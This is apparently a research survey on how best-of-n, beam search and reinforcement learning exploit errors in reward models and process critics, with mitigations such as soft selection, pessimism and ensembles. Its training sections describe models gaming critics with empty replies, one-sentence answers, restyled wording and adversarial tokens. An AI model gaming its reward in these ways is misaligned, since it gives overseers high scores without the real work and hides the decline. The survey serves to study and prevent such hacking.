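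Search can also make better use of a limited number of scores. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) gave each method 64 calls to the critic per MATH problem. Beam search reached 51.8% accuracy, compared with 42.4% for best-of-n. A majority vote among 64 solutions, with no critic, reached 44.6%, and a single solution reached 30.6%. Best-of-n used its calls on complete solutions, while beam search used them on partial ones, so beam search probably generated less text as well.

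Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that Monte Carlo tree search was the most accurate method at their largest generation budgets, followed by beam search, best-of-n and majority voting. Yu and colleagues' results might suggest the opposite for large budgets. When Chen and colleagues limited running time instead, best-of-n did best at first because it is simple and fast, and tree search overtook it only when given more time. They measured the accuracy of one answer, not coverage. Their test problems also came from the same sources as the critic's training data, so one would expect the critic to be most reliable on them.

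Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied search to models that reason at length before answering. They collected 2.5 million reasoning traces and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on the outcomes. At each step, the search chose between two continuations of a prefix, generated in blocks of 4,096 tokens. When more compute was available, they ran several independent searches. They chose the final answer by majority vote, weighting each answer by its estimated value.

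The tests were four sets of 30 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a budget of 256 responses.

| Method | Wang and colleagues' value model | Qwen2.5-Math PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no critic | 39.7% | 39.7% |
| Weighted vote, no search | 43.2% | 39.8% |
| Search plus weighted vote | 45.7% | 40.2% |

A single response was right 19.4% of the time, so most of the improvement came from sampling many responses and voting. The value model added 3.5 points by weighting the votes and another 2.5 by guiding the search. The PRM was larger but added almost nothing in either role.

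Search with the same value model also beat majority voting for larger base models, scoring 56.4% against 50.5% at 7 billion parameters and 61.0% against 59.6% at 14 billion. On AIME 2025, one of the four competitions, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse with search, scoring 59.6% against 67.0%, a difference of about two problems. The value model was trained on continuations from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so its estimates may suit the larger models less well. The larger models also had smaller budgets, which makes the gains hard to compare.

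This search design limits the damage the critic can do. A response of 16,000 tokens requires only about four choices, independent searches preserve some variety, and the final vote doesn't depend on one high score. Wang and colleagues found that the weighted vote worked much better than returning the highest-scoring response.

### How much the critic matters

Better critics reduce the problem. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* compares two scorers while keeping the models and the search the same. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including medicine, logic and mathematics. One scorer was the model's own confidence in its text, measured by perplexity, and the other was a PRM. The search kept between one and four prefixes and sampled the same number of next steps for each.

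At the widest setting, compared with no search, scoring by confidence raised accuracy by 0.1 points for Qwen but lowered it by 5.4 for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. Scoring with the PRM raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points, respectively. The averages at this width had standard errors of up to 3.7 points, so the losses are less certain than the larger gains.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* explains the contrast with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

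n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² )

Here Δ is how much better a correct candidate is than an incorrect one, and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors. The formula assumes normal errors and exactly one correct candidate. n̂ is about 8 when Δ/σ is 2 and about 91 when it is 3, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

n̂ marks roughly the number of candidates at which the highest score among the wrong ones is expected to match the correct one's score. Search can still be better than no search beyond that point. In the earlier example of one good candidate among sixteen, Δ/σ = 2, so sixteen exceeds n̂, yet picking the highest score selects the good candidate about 60% of the time, against 6% for a random choice. For accuracy to fall below that of a single sample, as it did for Llama and Mistral, something else must go wrong, such as the scorer rating fluent but mistaken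 steps above correct ones.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, compared several critics in both beam search and best-of-n. Their own critic, RSP, estimates two probabilities at each step: that the step breaks a valid solution, and that it repairs a flawed one. It then updates the probability that the solution so far is valid:

p(now) = p(before) × (1 − break) + (1 − p(before)) × repair

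If a solution is valid with probability 0.9, and the next step has a 0.1 probability of breaking a valid solution and a 0.05 probability of repairing an invalid one, the new probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815. Because each probability is calculated from the previous one, RSP can learn from final answers as well as from human judgements of individual steps.

The table shows results on MATH500 for a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 65.8% with a single sample. Beam search kept four prefixes throughout. The best-of-n figures are averages over values of n from 8 to 128.

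| Critic's training labels | Best-of-n | Beam search, 4 next steps per prefix | Beam search, 12 next steps per prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 76.0% | 62.3% | 61.4% |
| Final answers only | 77.9% | 73.1% | 74.9% |
| Both (RSP) | 78.3% | 76.0% | 79.8% |

The critic trained only on step labels improved accuracy by about 10 points in best-of-n, but beam search with it did worse than a single sample. With RSP, beam search improved as the number of candidates grew and ended slightly above the best-of-n average. A critic can therefore look adequate when ranking finished responses but still be too weak to guide a search.

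Gan and colleagues found the same difference when they trained RSP itself without final answers. Its average accuracy fell by 2.4 points in best-of-n (74.4% to 72.0%) and by 12.5 points in beam search (72.2% to 59.7%). The two averages cover different models and problem sets, so the drops aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is large.

Critics perform differently partly because they predict different things. Fadeeva and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter process reward model that judges steps and fine-tuned a copy on rollouts to predict outcomes. They used each to guide beam search with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on five problem sets. Average accuracy was 47.9% for a single sample, 46.0% for search with the step critic and 58.7% with the outcome critic. The step critic raised accuracy from 70.6% to 77.4% on MATH but lowered it from 56.0% to 44.8% on science questions.

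One OlympiadBench problem required an argument about prime numbers. The search, guided by the step critic, instead kept writing out terms of a sequence, up to the 21st. Every line was correct and scored 1.000, but none brought the solution closer.

Even with the outcome critic, search did not beat a simple vote among 25 complete solutions weighted by the step critic, which averaged 59.4% with about a fifth more generated text. Fadeeva and colleagues also widened the search from one prefix to eight, using 100 problems from each of three sets. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH, which contains the kind of problems the critics were trained on. On OlympiadBench and the science questions, its accuracy fell as the number of prefixes grew. With the step critic, the decline began at about five prefixes on OlympiadBench and three on the science questions.

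Chen and colleagues trained PRMs with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that accuracy rose quickly with size at first and then more slowly. They also found that critics can sometimes work on subjects they weren't trained on. A PRM trained on mathematics raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's score on one programming test from 81.1% to 86.0%, while one trained on code raised it to 84.2%. These results used best-of-n, which is less sensitive to the critic than beam search.

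It isn't known how wide a search can get before widening it further stops helping the better critics. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* considers at most 16 candidates per step, and Gan and colleagues at most 48. In both cases, accuracy with the best critic was highest at the widest setting. All the critics compared here produce a score directly. A critic that reasons through a step before scoring it might make fewer mistakes, but it would need more compute at every step, and these experiments don't test whether the extra accuracy would persist in a wide search.

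## Whether search or training exploits a critic's errors more

Experiments so far don't show that search exploits a critic's errors more than training does. The most extreme failures come from training, where models have learned to write empty or one-sentence responses that their critics score highly. In one large experiment that ran best-of-n sampling and training against the same reward models, the two methods gave responses of broadly similar quality at a given score. But search that chooses among options at every reasoning step can optimize a response against the critic much more strongly than best-of-n, and no matched experiment has yet compared it with training.

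### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more quality judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Then they optimized responses for the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

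They optimized in two ways: with best-of-n sampling, and with reinforcement learning, which trained the language model to earn higher proxy scores. Under both methods the gold score first rose and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

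Roughly, α measures the early benefit and β measures how quickly further optimization erodes it, and each method has its own values for both. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it with new data up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

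The table applies the formulas with invented coefficients: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.4 and β = 0.12 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 100 | out of reach | 1.24 |
| 400 | out of reach | 0.81 |

Best-of-n would need about 10⁴⁴ samples to reach 100 nats of KL. At 16 nats, best-of-n has lost its whole benefit while training is still improving, so best-of-n looks like the more dangerous method. Gao and colleagues found the same general pattern, with reinforcement learning using far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize it. Best-of-n stays close to the initial model, and its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Each training update starts from the previous update's model, and without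 a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of updates.

Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes use a lot of KL without affecting quality. If a model chooses evenly between two harmless phrasings at 100 places in a response, and training makes it always use the first, the KL divergence is 100 × ln 2, or 69 nats. Raising the probability of one harmful reply from 0.1% to 10% can matter much more, but takes only 0.37 nats.

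When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score peaked higher than that of best-of-n. This is the most direct evidence available, and it doesn't support the view that search exploits a critic's errors more. However, the only search method tested was selection among whole responses, and the models are small by current standards. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, so their scores may have agreed more closely than a reward model's scores would with a person's judgements.

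The experiment also tested the KL penalty, the usual protection in training. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so its effect on actual quality was much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Later versions of the scaling laws

Some training methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that such methods overoptimize too. They trained models to write summaries and had GPT-4 compare these with human-written ones. As the allowed KL divergence from the starting model grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell.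 Models allowed a large divergence did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, both fitted these win rates well, with about equal accuracy. The difference between the two formulas is therefore weak evidence that search and training fail through different mechanisms.

The newest work asks how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, model responses as having independent, normally distributed quality. They prove that

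gain in true quality ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Suppose p is 0.01. With 600 comparisons, extra KL stops raising the limit at 2.6 nats, and with 300,000 comparisons it stops at 8.7 nats. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore raises the largest possible gain by only 84%. Beyond the data limit the bound stays flat, so it caps the benefit of more optimization without predicting how much damage the excess will do.

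Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score that each proxy achieved. For the smallest proxy, ln M did almost as well, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the general finding that returns to more data diminish quickly.

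The law held for best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates and for an exponential tilt of 8,192 sampled responses, which approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. But a tilt only reweights responses that the base model has already written, so its KL can't exceed ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats, and it can't produce new kinds of text as real training can. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained models to future work, so the agreement between their two methods doesn't show that search and training behave alike.

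### How much pressure each method can apply

Although KL doesn't measure harm, it helps to show how far a method can move the output. The earlier bound for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives these figures:

| Procedure | Calculation | Maximum KL |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 complete responses | 6.91 − 1.00 | 5.9 nats |
| Best of 4 at one step | 1.39 − 0.75 | 0.64 nats |
| Best of 4 at each of 50 steps | 50 × 0.636 | 31.8 nats |

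Reaching 31.8 nats by choosing among complete responses would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ responses. Choosing at every step takes only 200 sampled steps, about as much text as four complete responses. In Aouad and colleagues' model, again with p = 0.01, a budget of 31.8 nats would be fully useful only after more than 10¹⁵ comparisons.

The two procedures also differ in how much they can raise the probability of any one response. Best-of-1,000 can multiply it by at most 1,000, so a response that the base model writes once in a billion attempts stays below one in a million. Choosing the best of four candidates at each of 50 steps can multiply it by up to 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, so rarity under the base model gives almost no protection against a response whose every step scores well.

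Both figures are maximums, because choosing among four nearly identical candidates at a step changes little. Greater pressure also raises quality when the score is sound. Suppose a response's score is the sum of 50 independent, normally distributed step scores. The best of four candidates at each step scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Over the whole response, this puts the total score 7.3 standard deviations above its mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000 complete responses. If half of the variance at each step is error, half of the gain is error in both cases, but the response chosen step by step still has the higher expected quality. The danger comes from critics whose highest scores are misleading, because choosing at every step reaches those scores with much less computation than choosing among complete responses.

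Training has no fixed ceiling of this kind, because each update changes what the model generates next. Suppose the base model writes an empty reply once in 100,000 attempts, and the critic overrates empty replies. Best-of-1,000 sampling returns an empty reply at most 1% of the time. If each training update increases the odds of an empty reply by half, its probability reaches 66% after 30 updates. The model first has to generate an empty reply by chance or reach one through progressively shorter replies, but it has many opportunities because it generates thousands of responses during training.

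### Training against process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. They did two training runs, each using only the scores of a process reward model (PRM) as the reward. They summarize the outcome as PRM rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs failed in different ways.

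With a small Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, roughly one of the 30 problems. The model had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. With a larger Qwen PRM, which identifies the first wrong step, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with the same single sentence, a statement that it would solve the problem step by step. The PRM gave this reply a perfect score because it contains no mathematical error.

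Tiwari and colleagues also tried to fool the PRMs without training a language model. They used the PRMs' gradients to search for tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions, then tested them on eight new ones. The table combines these results with those from training.

| PRM | Score of new flawed solutions | With 100 optimized tokens added | Score reached in training | Accuracy in training |
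|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.92 | above 0.8 | 3–4% at its peak |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.38 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0% |

The Qwen PRM withstood the added tokens but failed completely in training. The tokens couldn't easily hide a bad step, because the attack had to leave the flawed solution in place and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as that PRM's overall score. In training, the model being trained could drop the solution altogether. A PRM that resists one kind of optimization may therefore still fail under another.

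To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained model's 0.641, and the reworded ones 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy hardly improved. In an earlier test on ordinary solutions, rewording had changed the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. A PRM's bias toward certain wording may therefore go undetected until something optimizes for it.

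Tiwari and colleagues didn't run best-of-n or beam search with the PRMs, so these results don't show that training exploited the PRMs more than search would have. The gradient attack is a kind of search, but it doesn't account for whether a language model would ever write the text. The problems were also very hard for such a small model, which rarely wrote a correct solution that training could reinforce.

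Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) come closer to a matched comparison in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same solutions. One learned from human labels for each step, and the other from the underlying model's own judgements of where the first mistake was. In best-of-8 selection on three sets of mathematics problems, the two PRMs had average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%.

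The two PRMs gave different results when used for training. When Gadetsky and colleagues used the human-labelled PRM as the only reward for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the model collapsed in fewer than 50 updates and began to write empty or nearly empty responses. The same happened to a 1.5-billion-parameter model after several hundred updates. With the other PRM, both models finished training without signs of exploitation, and the smaller one was about 4 percentage points more accurate than a copy trained on correct final answers.

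The second PRM also had weaknesses. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model trained with it learned, after about 100 updates, to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked about the equation |2n − 7| = 3, the model explained that there were two cases to consider but solved neither, and the PRM gave this reply a score of 0.99.

The researchers then used the ordinary method to train a third PRM on labels generated by the second. A model trained against it learned to put the whole solution into one long step rather than write empty responses. So the form of exploitation seems to depend more on the pattern of the labels than on how the PRM learned from them.

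The tie in best-of-8 shows that a PRM can look adequate for light selection and still fail in training, but not that search is safer at equal strength. Best-of-8 can move the output by only 1.2 nats of KL divergence, while a full training run used the PRM's scores on about 272,000 responses (64 prompts × 8 responses × 532 updates). The KL penalty in these runs was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. At the optimum of the standard objective, a lead of 0.1 in total score would multiply a response's relative probability by e¹⁰⁰, so the penalty gave little protection against large errors in the critic.

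Exploitation can also be more gradual. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the PRM's score on validation data kept rising during training while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. Training several PRMs on different parts of the data didn't prevent this. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports the same pattern for a video-editing agent, whose process reward rose from the thirtieth update on while its score for the finished task fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. In both cases, a developer who watched only the critic's score would have missed the decline.

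### A perfect ranking helps search more reliably

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a difference between using a reward model for best-of-n search and using it for training. If a reward model always ranks a better response above a worse one, no other reward model can do better in best-of-n. In training, the size of the differences between scores matters as well as their order, so a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the language model arbitrarily slowly, and a much less accurate one can improve it faster.

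Training depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores among responses that the model currently tends to write. Suppose the three most common responses to a prompt have true qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A reward model gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and keeps the rest of its range for text that the language model almost never writes. The order is perfect, and best-of-n picks the best of the three whenever all are available. In training, the scores give the algorithm almost no reason to prefer one common response to another. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

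(reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer.

In one experiment on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, a strong reward model defined the true reward. A second scorer ranked responses in the same order as the true reward but with smaller differences between their scores. Training with this scorer raised the true reward more slowly than training with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the Pythia model's own response pairs correctly. Over the first couple of epochs, training with one ordinary reward model raised the true reward more than training with the true reward did. After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy.

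A perfectly accurate reward model has no ranking errors to exploit, so it can be a poor teacher only because training with it improves the model slowly. Razin and colleagues found that with imperfect reward models, longer training made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall. Ranking accuracy still matters for these models because it makes exploitation less likely.

For search, the guarantee applies only to finished responses, because beam search can fail even with exact values for every prefix. So one accuracy figure isn't enough to establish that a critic is suitable for both search and training.

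### Preventing exploitation during training

Developers can often keep a PRM useful in training by limiting what it rewards. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a PRM that writes out its reasons before judging each step. Without safeguards, a model could earn the maximum reward of 1.0 by appending an already solved problem to its response. They therefore gave zero reward to any response unless it contained exactly one final answer and ended there. With this rule, the trained model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching the correct answers. However, a format rule blocks only the tricks that developers have anticipated.

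Another option is to reduce the critic's influence over time. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* lowered the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, after which only the result of the task counted. The agent kept the benefit of early guidance, and the reward hacking diminished. Adding a ground-truth reward may not be enough. When Gadetsky and colleagues added one for 10% of the data, one model began to exploit the human-labelled PRM earlier than it did without the ground-truth reward.

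Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, remove the incentive mathematically. They subtract the average step reward of a response from each of its steps:

new step reward = step reward − average step reward in the response

Suppose a good step earns 1, a poor step −1, and a correct final answer another 1. A wrong solution with ten good steps totals 10, while a correct one with four good steps and one poor step totals 4. Subtracting each response's average step reward makes its step rewards add up to zero, so the totals become 0 and 1, and the correct solution scores higher. Its good steps now earn 0.4 each and its poor step −1.6, so training still favors good steps over poor ones.

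Forbes and colleagues checked the method on about 84,000 existing solutions. Under the original rewards, 3.2% of the solutions had a wrong answer but the highest total reward for their question, and after the correction none did. They didn't train a model in this test. The method can't help a search at inference because it needs an answer key. Without one, the corrected scores of all finished responses would tie at zero.

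Developers can also refresh the critic during training by labelling the model's latest responses, retraining the critic on them and then continuing to train the model. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting a training run of length d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β · d · log k to the gold score. With the invented coefficients used earlier, four rounds at 100 nats would raise the gain from 1.24 to 2.90. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up. It can't hold for every k, because the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases. Developers could also refresh a search critic by labelling the responses that search selects.

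### Which risks are easier to contain

The case for search is that it changes little of the system. It can return only text that the base model proposes, and if the critic is faulty, an operator can switch the search off and get the original model back. Selecting among whole responses also firmly limits how much more likely any one response can become.

That limit weakens quickly when the search chooses at every step. Each prompt also starts a new search, which may lead to text that nobody has tested. If an operator tests the system with four candidates per step and later allows 64, the earlier tests no longer cover the system in use. The operator can switch off a faulty critic, but only after noticing a problem.

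Errors learned in training stay in the weights and can affect replies to prompts that weren't used in training. But developers can test the exact weights users will get before releasing them, and can choose an earlier checkpoint instead. Such testing easily catches a collapse into empty replies, but it could miss a slight preference for confident wording. Tiwari and colleagues needed a special rewording test to measure how much of their model's gains came from style.

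The risks from training and search can add up. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, one PRM ranks responses both during training and at inference. A model trained this way is likely to write more text that the PRM overrates, so a later search with the same PRM has more overrated responses to choose from. A second, independent critic might reveal the problem by giving these responses lower scores, if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

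### The comparison nobody has made

A fair test would use one base model, one frozen critic and one set of prompts. Researchers would run best-of-n, search over reasoning steps and reinforcement learning, each at several strengths, and judge the results without relying on the critic. None of the experiments described here did all of this. Gao and colleagues used the same reward models for search and training, but the only search they tested was selection among whole responses. In 2022 they listed beam search and other forms of steering as future work. Gadetsky and colleagues used the same PRMs for selection and training, but with different versions of the language model and very different amounts of optimization.

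The strengths of search and training could be matched by KL, computation or critic score. Matching by KL would repeat the problem that Gao and colleagues warned about. Matching by computation makes the comparison depend on how much the system is used. Gadetsky and colleagues' training run generated about 272,000 responses once, whereas best-of-8 generates seven extra responses for every prompt, so search's extra responses outnumber training's after about 39,000 prompts. Comparing true quality at equal critic scores comes closest to measuring which method exploits errors more. If quality were consistently lower under search at the same score, search would be exploiting that critic's errors more than training does.

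To measure safety, the test would also need to count rare, severe failures. A method could improve the average while making dangerous replies 100 times more common, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Even at the higher rate, testers would need about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply. Tiwari and colleagues tested their optimized tokens on only eight held-out solutions.

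## Search methods that rely less on the critic

Operators often can't replace an imperfect critic, but they can change how the search uses its scores. The search can favour high scores less strongly, account for uncertainty in them, keep candidates that the critic ranks lower, or reverse earlier choices. Each of these methods depends on an assumption about the critic's errors, and most work best when those errors are random.

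### Choosing less greedily

Soft best-of-n is the smallest change to best-of-n sampling. The base model writes n responses, and the procedure draws one at random, with probabilities that rise with the score r:

P(response i) = e^(λ·rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λ·rⱼ)

If four responses score 1.2, 0.4, 2.1 and −0.3, ordinary best-of-n always returns the third. With λ = 1, soft best-of-n returns the third 60% of the time and the first 24% of the time. With λ = 0, it ignores the scores, and with a very large λ, it behaves like ordinary best-of-n.

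In the earlier example, the reward model's scores are sound except that the 1% of responses it scores highest are worthless. Best-of-256 returns a worthless response 92% of the time, and its expected quality is 0.08. If the soft version chooses from the same 256 responses, using score percentiles between 0 and 1 and λ = 10, it returns a worthless response about 10% of the time, and its expected quality is about 0.8.

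Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting instead of the soft version's two (n and λ). It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. When scores are evenly distributed, the result is within 0.007 nats of the exponential tilt with the same average score, which is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent overoptimization. In the experiments, its true reward rose and then fell as μ grew, much as it did for best-of-n.

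HedgeTune, from the same paper, finds where to stop. It needs a set of responses with both the critic's scores and true rewards. It converts the scores to percentiles, estimates how expected true reward changes with the setting (n, λ or μ), and solves for the point where the change is zero. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which

Cov(true reward, score percentile) = 0

among the responses the procedure returns. While the covariance is positive, shifting probability towards higher scores still improves the output. For best-of-n in the example above, the solution lies between 9 and 10 candidates, where expected quality is 0.81.

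Khalaf and colleagues tested tuned soft selection on 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt, after altering the scores so that, among the top-scoring responses, higher scores meant worse responses. When they altered only the top 5%, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. In their runs with small trained reward models, tuning reached the peak true reward where there was one. Where any amount of selection lowered true reward, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the critic.

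The true rewards are hard to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use, but either could have the same errors as the critic. The labelled sample must also include the responses that cause true reward to decline. A random sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing none from the top 1%, and the estimated curve would then show no decline. If the fault is confined to the top 0.01%, it takes about 30,000 labelled responses to have a 95% chance of including even one example. HedgeTune also assumes that true reward has a single peak, which isn't guaranteed. A setting tuned on an average over prompts may be too aggressive for some of them.

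### A penalty that holds as n grows

In best-of-n, the number of candidates determines both how much the search explores and how far it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called inference-time pessimism. Its target distribution is

new probability of y = π₀(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − c) / β)

where π₀ is the base model's probability, r̂ the reward model's score, β a setting for caution, and c a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses that score below c never appear. Above c, the multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, whereas the exponential tilt from a KL penalty can multiply a high-scoring response's probability enormously.

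The algorithm first samples N responses and uses their scores to estimate the cutoff c. Suppose the scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, the maximum possible score is 1, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.5, and the multipliers are 0, 0, 1.5 and 2.5, which average 1 as required. The algorithm goes through the responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first it accepts. In this example, it always accepts a response that scores 1.0, accepts one that scores 0.8 with probability 0.6, and rejects the others. With β = 1, it could return any of the four responses, with probabilities from 14% to 34%.

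For large enough N, the loss in true reward compared with a better way of answering is at most, up to constant factors,

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

where ε² is again the reward model's mean squared error and C the coverage. N doesn't appear in the bound, so extra samples can't make the guarantee worse. Performance can still fall with N if it started out better than the bound. With the best β, which is ε/√C, the bound matches the lowest loss that any method can guarantee from the same information, apart from constants. Since ε and C are normally unknown, an operator has to find β by experiment.

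The limit on the multiplier works well against rare faults. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one response in a thousand is worthless but gets the top score, and that the quality of the others is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Best-of-1,000 returns a worthless response 63% of the time, and average quality is 0.37. With β = 0.1, pessimism returns a worthless one about 0.4% of the time however large N is, and average quality is 0.85. If the same fault affected 5% of the base model's responses, pessimism would return a worthless one about 20% of the time.

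Huang and colleagues compared pessimism with best-of-n at 8,192 candidates, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini, four reward models and three sets of questions. Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest gain was with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the base model and pessimism was 0.9% more accurate. The comparison favoured pessimism because the researchers chose the best β but fixed n at a large value.

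In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that the more complicated method is unnecessary. They measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new response to a reference response, because reward models learn from such comparisons. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure, while pessimism can do arbitrarily worse. Too large an n still causes overoptimization, so they add a variant whose guarantee also doesn't get worse as n grows. It penalizes output whose probability exceeds a set multiple of its probability under the base model.

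The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. Win rate suits ordinary chat, but it counts a dangerous reply as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. For safety, expected reward is the better measure if the reward scale gives severe harm enough weight. Cautious search can also worsen results under either measure. *Best-of-Tails* points out that it can miss outstanding responses when the scores are informative.

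### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach is to score each response with several models and distrust scores on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted).

Suppose three models give response A scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and response B scores of 4.0, 1.5 and 1.4. The mean rule selects B, by 2.3 to 2.0, because one model's high score outweighs the other two. The worst-case rule selects A, by 1.9 to 1.4. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also selects A, by about 2.0 to 1.6.

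Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on preferences generated by a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The five differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the ensembles improved the final true score by about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the five models' scores still led to overoptimization, but the true score did not decline under the other two combination rules.

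Later work found limits to this success. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023), ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Some exploits survived because every member made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that with unbiased members, the shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members. It also notes that members fine-tuned from one base model may share errors that averaging does not remove.

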